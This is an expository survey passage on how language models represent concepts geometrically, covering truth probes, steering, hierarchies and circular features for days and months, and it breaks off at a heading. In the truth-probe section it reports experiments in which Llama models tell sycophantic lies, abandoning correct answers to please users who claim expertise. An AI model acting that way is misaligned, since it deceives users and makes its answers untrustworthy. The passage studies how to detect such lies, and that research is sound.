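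An activation can be described as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Stretching the activation space stretches the directions too and leaves the coefficients unchanged, so the description still holds. But many different sets of directions and coefficients can add up to the same activations, and extra assumptions, such as that few features are active at a time, only narrow the options.

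Common measurements also differ in how much they assume. Yao and colleagues sort them by the transformations that leave them unchanged:

| Transformations that leave the result unchanged | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Number of independent directions; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift | Cosine between two directions; effective rank; intrinsic dimension; nearest neighbours |
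| Rotation and a shift only | Length; distance; strength of a steering push |

Researchers can move between rows within a single study without stating it. Yao and colleagues' main example is a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a difference in means between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. In one experiment, they added this vector to activations, where its length matters. In another, they scaled it to length 1 and removed the corresponding direction, where its original length is irrelevant. Both experiments changed the model's behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues treat them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider each result valid but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either experiment supports.

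The meaning of an angle also depends on where in the model it is measured. Attention depends on the dot products of queries and keys, so one can stretch a head's queries along one direction and shrink its keys along the same direction without changing any output, but this changes the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on these cosines, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply to angles there.

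Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one actual set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model, but they argue that drawing a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles recur across training runs. Their paper analyses what claims mean and reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show that any particular finding is false. It does imply that ten successful probes and ten successful steering experiments count as twenty results for the same hypothesis only if someone specifies how the two kinds of vector correspond.

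### Categories as shapes, hierarchies as right angles

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite that would give word pairs like "king" and "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) extends the theory to these concepts. It uses whitened unembeddings and requires that pushing an activation along the animal direction make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must then have the same projection onto that direction, and every other word must have a projection of zero. The shared projection gives the direction a natural length, so it becomes a vector that one can add and subtract.

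Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" gives (0, 1, 0), which represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals and is perpendicular to "animal". The difference between birds and mammals, (0, −1, 1), is also perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues proved that these right angles follow from their definition whenever one concept is a subtype of another. A category with several members becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner per member. For example, mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a tetrahedron. The researchers reported finding these patterns in Gemma and Llama 3 models for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

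In a 2025 blog post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the same patterns appear for meaningless concepts. They reran the published code with five made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories also formed polytopes and showed the same right angles. Animal categories did too when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

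The mathematical explanation begins with whitening, which could make every token perpendicular to every other if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. Even arbitrary categories would then produce the predicted right angles. For example, given six tokens, "a" to "f", one could call the first three "bleggs", divide the bleggs into three made-up subtypes, and find all the predicted right angles. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. But random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Random points also easily form polytopes. Four points almost always form a tetrahedron, and in a space this large a further random point practically never falls inside it.

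Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy were perpendicular to "sadness", and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This argument is less convincing, because opposites occur in similar contexts and often have similar vectors, as "East" and "West" do in GPT-2. The made-up categories and the untrained unembeddings are much stronger evidence. A reader commenting on the post pointed out another problem with plots of this kind, including the original one. The mammal words help determine both the animal axis and the mammal axis, so they can be expected to score highly on both.

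Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. The closest thing is a conference talk about their paper, in which Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosines between concept vectors with distances in WordNet and with the cosines between shuffled vectors. They concluded that the real cosines capture relations of meaning. A match with WordNet distances is more informative than right angles alone, because it depends on which concepts are close. But they did not present the comparison as an answer to the critique, and shuffled vectors are a different control from made-up categories.

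Better evidence that the hierarchy is real comes from Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often in text, and worked out what this does to word2vec vectors, using the M* table of word counts from the second section. Suppose the entry in such a table is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the pairs flower–tree and bird–fish, and 0.1 for any plant with any animal. The pattern that gives plants +1 and animals −1 has a strength of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3. The pattern that separates only flower from tree has a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the one for bird and fish. (The strongest pattern of all, at 1.7, gives every word the same number and separates nothing.)

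The broad division therefore comes before the finer ones, and the patterns are perpendicular to one another, although the table reflects the hierarchy only through its counts. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for larger trees, as long as the entries are positive and shrink with distance. They also found it in word2vec embeddings and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. The critique has less force here, since there is no reason to expect a category of toasters and penguins among the strongest patterns. But the result also weakens the original interpretation, because the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies if word counts already produce the geometry.

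### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that concepts are defined by their attributes. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold. The threshold divides the embedding space in two, with the objects that have the attribute on one side. A concept is the region where the half-spaces for its attributes overlap. "Bird" might require flying, having feathers and laying eggs, while "eagle" adds hunting and so occupies a smaller region inside the region for "bird". The concepts form a lattice, which means that every pair has a meet, the region that satisfies the attributes of both, and a join, the smallest concept that includes both.

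Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. But the proof works for any table of objects and attributes, including a random one, so finding a lattice is no more informative than finding a polytope. The evidence has to come from testing whether the regions match real concepts.

To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, food, events and mental phenomena from WordNet, and used GPT-4o to label each word's attributes. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fitted directions recovered these labels with F1 scores of 70 to 83 percent, compared with 45 to 50 percent for random directions. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) Xiong then used the attributes to predict which concepts are subtypes of others, and scored between 57 and 77 percent. A simpler method based on averages did worse except on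 plants in Mistral 7B, where it scored 60.5 percent against 57.1.

The first result is good evidence for linear readouts of attributes, though another language model assigned the labels, so they may be wrong. The evidence for set operations is weaker. For "dog" and "wolf", the join gave sensible general terms such as "predator", "animal" and "canine". The meet should contain only things that are both, but for "cat" and "lion" it returned "cat", "kitten", "tiger" and "panther", which looks more like a list of similar animals than an intersection.

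### Predicting behaviour from angles

Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the angles between concept directions predict what a model does, which they should not do if they were only an accident of scale. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it "soft", and across pairs of scales, the size and direction of such side effects followed the cosine between the two directions. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-weight model, but so were the intended effects, so the larger model may be harder to steer.

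The cosines between the directions also resembled the associations in the human survey. The first three principal components held more than 45 percent of the directions' variance in the small model and more than 33 percent in the large one, compared with the 9 percent that any three components would have held if all 32 directions had been perpendicular. Steering a model towards one quality is therefore likely to change others too.

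Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used angles to predict mistakes in models that nobody had altered. Their idea is that concepts interfere when their directions are too close. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, an activation that contains one unit of the first and none of the second still has a projection of 0.5 onto the second. The model may then have trouble telling which concepts are present. For a combination of n directions a₁ to aₙ, they define

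interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all the other directions j. With two directions, this is half the absolute cosine between them. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), a post that the Harvard institute published in November, presents the measure as a way to find difficult cases without first testing the model on them.

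The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language with commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Lu and colleagues varied the size of the models and the share of possible commands used in training, from 4 to 80 percent. Every model that was neither nearly perfect nor mostly wrong did worse on new commands whose words had a high interference score. Differences in command length or in how often words occurred together did not explain this.

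They then tested two-step questions such as "the birth year of the author of *1984*". They recorded activations for the separate steps, "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, because the type of prompt otherwise had the largest effect on the angles. They kept only questions for which the model knew the answer to both steps. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the combined question fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855. The pattern was similar in OLMo 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. The correlation compares groups of questions with similar scores, which evens out differences between individual questions, so interference predicts accuracy on any one question less well than the number suggests.

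The same approach worked for facts in other languages. The researchers compared the activation for an English question, such as one about the capital of Spain, with a set of directions typical of the target language. Interference predicted errors in every language they tested on two Llama models. On Qwen, it did not predict errors for Chinese, perhaps because Qwen's training included so much Chinese that the model can recall facts in Chinese directly, without combining an English fact with the target language.

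These predictions use ordinary cosines after centring, without a causal inner product. Their success suggests that ordinary angles in the residual stream contain information about a model's behaviour, even if theory doesn't guarantee it. The method needs some test results, since Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose the layer for each task. They also did not move any directions apart to see whether the errors disappeared. Questions whose two steps have similar activations may be difficult for some other reason, in which case interference would help predict errors without causing them.

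## Reading properties with trained probes

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. The probe learns its direction through this training, whereas a difference in means computes one by averaging labelled examples.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the usual procedure when they looked for signs of truth in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, each with a label of 1 for true or 0 for false. They ran the model on every statement and recorded the activation at the final full stop in each of the 32 layers. For each layer, they trained a separate probe on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478. The test needs new statements because a probe with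 4,096 weights can memorise its training examples. The formula is

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average training activation and w is the vector of learned weights. Suppose a probe for the financial sense of "bank" has μ = (1.5, 1.5) and w = (2, −2). For the money bank, h = (2, 1), and subtracting μ leaves (0.5, −0.5). The dot product with w is 2, so the probability of the financial sense is 0.88. For the river bank, h = (1, 2), so the dot product is −2 and the probability is 0.12.

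Many studies score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

If the property is a number, such as a year, the probe is a regression. Ridge regression, the most common kind, chooses the weights that minimise

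sum of (predicted value − true value)² + λ × (length of w)²

The second term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in new examples that the predictions account for.

### Grammatical trees

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which reads relations between words. In "the dog chased the cat", a grammatical tree links "chased" to "dog" and to "cat", and each noun to its own "the". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dog" and "cat" are 2 apart and the two articles are 4 apart. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, the probe learns one matrix B, the same for all sentences, such that

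(length of Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ)² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Squaring the distance makes a good fit possible. If B maps "chased" to (0, 0), "dog" to (1, 0) and "cat" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, matching the number of links between them in the tree. Each further link can use a new axis at right angles to the others.

To draw the tree for a new sentence, a program starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a word not yet in the tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) identifies this procedure as Prim's algorithm. The distances don't show which word in a link governs the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for each word's depth in the tree, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes. The distances also don't show the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system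 represents syntax in large language models* (2024) presents the polar probe, which adds type and direction.

Simpler probes can test whether a model separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested this on 25 models with 67 datasets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. Probes succeeded on 13 percent of the datasets in the smallest model, Pythia 14M, and on 94 percent in Qwen3 14B.

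### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model, from "Los Angeles" to "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Ridge regression then predicted latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. These were the R² scores on new names, 60 percent of the way through the layers:

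| Property | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. But a probe could draw this map even if the activations only showed which country a place was in, because it could learn each country's location from the training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country out of the training data and tested the probes on it. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes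 put missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark consider the test weak evidence for a real map, since a hierarchy of regional features could give the same result.

Place names also contain clues to location, such as "-ville" or "San". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a program can predict the coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names, without a language model. It reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. The probes closed 63 to 77 percent of the gap between these baselines and a perfect score, so the activations contain much more information about location than the spelling does. For New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number, the letters alone scored 0.33,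 about the same as the best probe. The probe scores there are therefore not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

Fixed word vectors are another baseline. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. The study used small models and few cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark objected, but Karkada and colleagues have since proved that a linear probe can read coordinates from word statistics alone. A probe can therefore score well on places even if the model does nothing like reasoning about geography.

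A third baseline is the same network before training. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) probed a transformer for the latitude of street intersections in Manhattan and got an R² of 0.988. The same network with random weights scored 0.534, so a score of 0.5 would not have shown that the network learned latitude in training.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether Llama 2 represents the truth of simple statements in the same way across topics. To choose which activations to probe, they gave the 13B model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. One group of activations that shifted the answer towards "TRUE" lay at the end of the statement, so they probed the activations at the full stop there.

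Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, in both the 13B and the 70B model. The change of topic matters because wording alone is often enough to judge a comparison. Garg's baseline, a program that saw only the wording, judged the comparisons with 97 to 99 percent accuracy, since a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. On the Spanish words, its accuracy fell to 49 percent, while the probes reached 97 percent.

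Truth also tends to correlate with probability, because false statements are often unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe on text without factual claims that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. This probe did well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability almost coincide. Negation reverses the relation. For example, the 70B model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The probability probe did worse than chance on datasets of such statements. The truth probes must therefore detect something other than probability, although it could still be a property close to truth, such as being commonly believed.

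### How far truth probes carry over

Poulis and colleagues' results depend heavily on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form, but their AUROC was close to 0 on sentences with "not". They had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match, and a match makes the plain sentence true but the negated one false. From the middle layers on, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

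Probes trained on simpler statements failed on harder ones, and using a later layer didn't fix this. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. Probes trained on statements with one arithmetic operation also did much worse on statements with two or three. The tests covered four models with at most 9 billion weights each. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop.

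When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before statements of simple facts, the truth directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. Other changes of format do less harm. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on plain statements still had an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B when the statements appeared in a chat. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites other weaknesses, including a 2025 finding by Haller and colleagues that paraphrases and typos disturb truth probes.

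In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

These probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect such lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its first answer for the user's. The probes also failed, with a similar score, when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers labeled true statements as lies in this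 test, since they broke the user's expectation, and a perfect detector of literal truth would therefore have scored 0.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. So one direction works for all of these datasets, but training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. That direction might still miss a kind of lie that the datasets don't include. Training the base model to be a chatbot seems to make probes worse at detecting kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

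Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from the angle between its direction and that of a probe trained on the target data (R² = 0.98). They measured the angle using an inner product weighted by the covariance of the target data; the ordinary cosine gave an R² of 0.56. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, which makes the result less surprising, because a probe does well when its scores agree with those of a probe that already works.

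### What else a probe can learn

High accuracy may come from the probe instead of the activations. If the vectors show which word they belong to, a powerful probe can simply memorise the right answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. Nothing about grammar can help with this control task, and the probe has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent, were as follows:

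| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes predict grammar equally well, but the large nonlinear one can learn almost any labels. This is a reason to use the smallest probe that still predicts grammar well. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part-of-speech tags, but dropout, then the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, did not reliably raise it.

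Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a control task requires different skills from part-of-speech tagging, because it gives "love" the same tag everywhere, while in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. That accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word from its vector, so selectivity reflects both this and the power of the probe.

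Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success on a task from activations at different positions in a text. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To control for this, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

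A control task with random labels can't reveal that a probe has learned a correlated property, because shuffling the labels destroys that correlation too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the model follows its instructions in every training example. The truth and the prescribed answer can then predict each other perfectly, so adding more data of the same kind won't show which one the probe reads. The remedy is to test the probe on data where the correlated properties differ, as Marks and Tegmark did with probability and Gurnee and Tegmark did with missing countries.

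The problem also affects probes for personal characteristics. Garg re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama 2 Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. A classifier using only the words of the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent. Language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat itself, had written the conversations to reveal these traits, so we can't tell from the scores whether Llama represents the traits.

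### From decoding to use

Many different directions can predict a property equally well, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, and accuracy doesn't show which of them the model uses, if any. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a striking example in Llama 2 7B. They trained probes to read the birth years of 8,000 people from the activation at the end of each name, then tested the directions by swapping. For a person born in the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, they changed the first activation to

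h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁) v

where v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. This gives the first person the second one's value along v and leaves everything else alone. If the model uses v for birth years, its continuation of "was born in 19" should move from 2 towards 8.

| Direction | Error in reading the year | Typical error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.07 | 3.7 decades |
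| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained to make the swap work | 0.69 | 2.5 decades |

An error of 1 in the middle column would be no better than always guessing the average year. The probe that read the years best had no effect, since the error was 3.7 decades with or without the swap. Ridge regression did nearly as well as the direction trained for the purpose, but even the trained direction moved the answer only part of the way.

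The reason lies in how regression distributes its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the birth year, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates the direction. If λ/n is 0.1, they become 0.45 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues measured the reading error on the same names they had trained on, which flatters the probe without a penalty. They also picked the λ that made the swap work best, and a λ chosen for accuracy may do worse.

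Truth probes show a similar gap between reading and steering. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", on a scale where 1 equals the model's confidence in true statements. In the 13B model, using statements about cities and their negations as training data, the logistic probe's direction scored 0.33 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85, although both classified the test statements about equally well. Training tilts a logistic probe's direction to reduce interference from other features, which helps with reading but not with steering.

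However, success in such a test doesn't prove what a direction represents. The difference-in-means direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it predicted truth poorly on other datasets. Steering can also work by changing a related concept, as in the side effects Kozlowski and Boutyline measured.

The complementary test removes the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does this for the direction d that separates languages, by setting each activation's projection to its average:

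h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Steering experiments can also add random vectors of the same length as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's output. If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still be using information about the property from elsewhere. When Ying and colleagues removed their best truth direction and trained a new probe, it found another accurate direction at right angles to the first. Repeating the process a few more times gave the same result. A convincing removal test therefore needs an erasure method that removes all the linear traces at once.

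Some studies find that models use part of what a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answers. The rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random features.

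Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in an MLP layer of Llama 2 7B whose value followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this unit at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a work. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who pushed the activations for city names away from their correct coordinates. The models then did worse at naming which country each city was in.

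Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions on factual questions and compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction, which works for every kind of statement, lowered them by about 7 percent. The effects are small, and a test made up of factual questions favours directions trained on facts. But the general direction may play little part in producing the model's answers, even though it is better at detecting falsehoods across many situations.

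## Circles, curves and separate clusters

A single direction suits a concept that runs from less to more, such as softness or year of birth, but not the days of the week. If the seven days lie in order along a line, Monday and Sunday end up farthest apart, even though Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. With a second direction, the days can lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

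In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in two models. They used a sparse autoencoder to get a large set of directions, grouped the ones with high cosine similarity and plotted the activations within each group. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group, because the first mostly measured how strongly the group was active.

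A circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace, so these results are compatible with the broader versions of the linear representation hypothesis, but they conflict with the narrower claim that every feature has its own single direction.

However, any two directions span a plane, so a plane could just contain two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can rotate the axes so that its parts are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Their example of independent parts is a place's latitude and longitude. A circle meets neither condition. If its radius is 1 and the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0, and a similar restriction applies whichever way the axes point. Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers scored each group by how far it was from being reducible. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2,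 the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and the researchers don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right.

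They then trained a linear probe that maps the activation of a day's name onto a circle, with day number j at the point

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7))

For each question, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and found that the answer depended on the point's angle.

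These experiments are good evidence that the rest of the model uses the plane to identify which day the question is about. They don't show that the model calculates the answer by rotating around the circle. A model that found the nearest of seven points and looked up the answer in a table would produce the same results.

### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper on symmetry that word counts alone can produce these circles. They start from the M* table described in the section on word2vec, which records how far each word pair's co-occurrence departs from chance. If the entry for two days depends only on the gap between them, Monday and Wednesday have the same entry as Thursday and Saturday. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both days forward by the same amount doesn't change the entry.

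For example, let the association be 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for a gap of two days and 0.1 for a gap of three. The first three rows of the table are:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tue | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

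Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. A table like this is circulant, and its eigenmodes are sines and cosines.

To see why, place the seven days at equal angles around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and give each day the cosine of its angle θ. Multiplying by the table replaces each day's number with a weighted sum of all seven. The two days that are n steps away from a given day have the same weight, and their cosines add up to

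cos(θ + n × 51.4°) + cos(θ − n × 51.4°) = 2 cos(n × 51.4°) cos θ

Every term in the weighted sum is therefore a multiple of cos θ, and the total is

(1 + 2 × 0.5 cos 51.4° + 2 × 0.2 cos 102.9° + 2 × 0.1 cos 154.3°) × cos θ = 1.35 cos θ

The calculation multiplies each day's number by 1.35, so the cosine pattern is an eigenmode with an eigenvalue of 1.35. The sine of θ gives another eigenmode with the same eigenvalue. Word2vec-style vectors consist of a word's numbers in the strongest eigenmodes, so each day gets two coordinates proportional to cos θ and sin θ, which put it on a circle.

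Patterns that go around two or three times as fast are also eigenmodes, and they também come in pairs. Both patterns in a pair have the same eigenvalue, which is 0.54 for the first pair and 0.30 for the second. Another pattern, with an eigenvalue of 2.6, gives every day the same number, and centring removes it. The remaining six eigenvalues add up to 4.4, and the slowest pair contributes 2.7 of that. A PCA plot of the days would therefore show a circle that accounts for about 62 percent of the variance. The other 38 percent lies in four dimensions that the plot leaves out.

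The months and years in Wikipedia fit the assumption well. Their associations depend mostly on the gap in time between them and fall off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. "May" is an exception among the fixed word vectors because it is also used as a verb.

### Ripples, maps and missing months

Years don't repeat, so the table for them doesn't wrap around. Its eigenmodes are still waves, but the strongest one completes less than a full cycle between the first year and the last. The first two components therefore draw an open loop instead of a circle. Further components are faster and weaker waves. If the association fades over a distance σ, the size of the wave with frequency k is

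√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

A plot of three or more components shows the faster waves as ripples along the curve. Researchers have found such ripples in language models' vectors for calendar years and number lines, and the derivation explains them without assuming any special mechanism in the model. The curve that Karkada and colleagues computed from Wikipedia also has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles about the wars mention those years together.

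The same waves explain why linear probes can read dates and places. A probe that predicts a year has to build a straight line out of waves by adding them with suitable weights. For a position x that runs from −π to π over one full cycle, the sum is

x = 2 (sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …)

The first wave accounts for 61 percent of the variation in x, and the first three for 83 percent. A few components are therefore enough to estimate a date roughly, but a precise estimate also needs the fast waves. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error with r components falls roughly as 1/r for positions on a line and 1/√r for positions on a map.

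States on a map are unevenly spaced, which rules out exact formulas. Karkada and colleagues instead built a table in which the association between two US states depends only on the distance between them, and computed its eigenmodes numerically. The strongest ones vary slowly across the map, and the main components of Gemma 2 2B's activations look similar. (They left out Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.)

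The months also form a circle without any direct information about which months occur together. To simulate deleting every sentence that mentions two months, Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together and set all the month–month entries to the value expected by chance. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order, again leaving out "May". The order comes from the rest of the vocabulary, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A small table with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover it, but a table with number words in place of the seasonal words was not.

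### Circles that a model does not compute with

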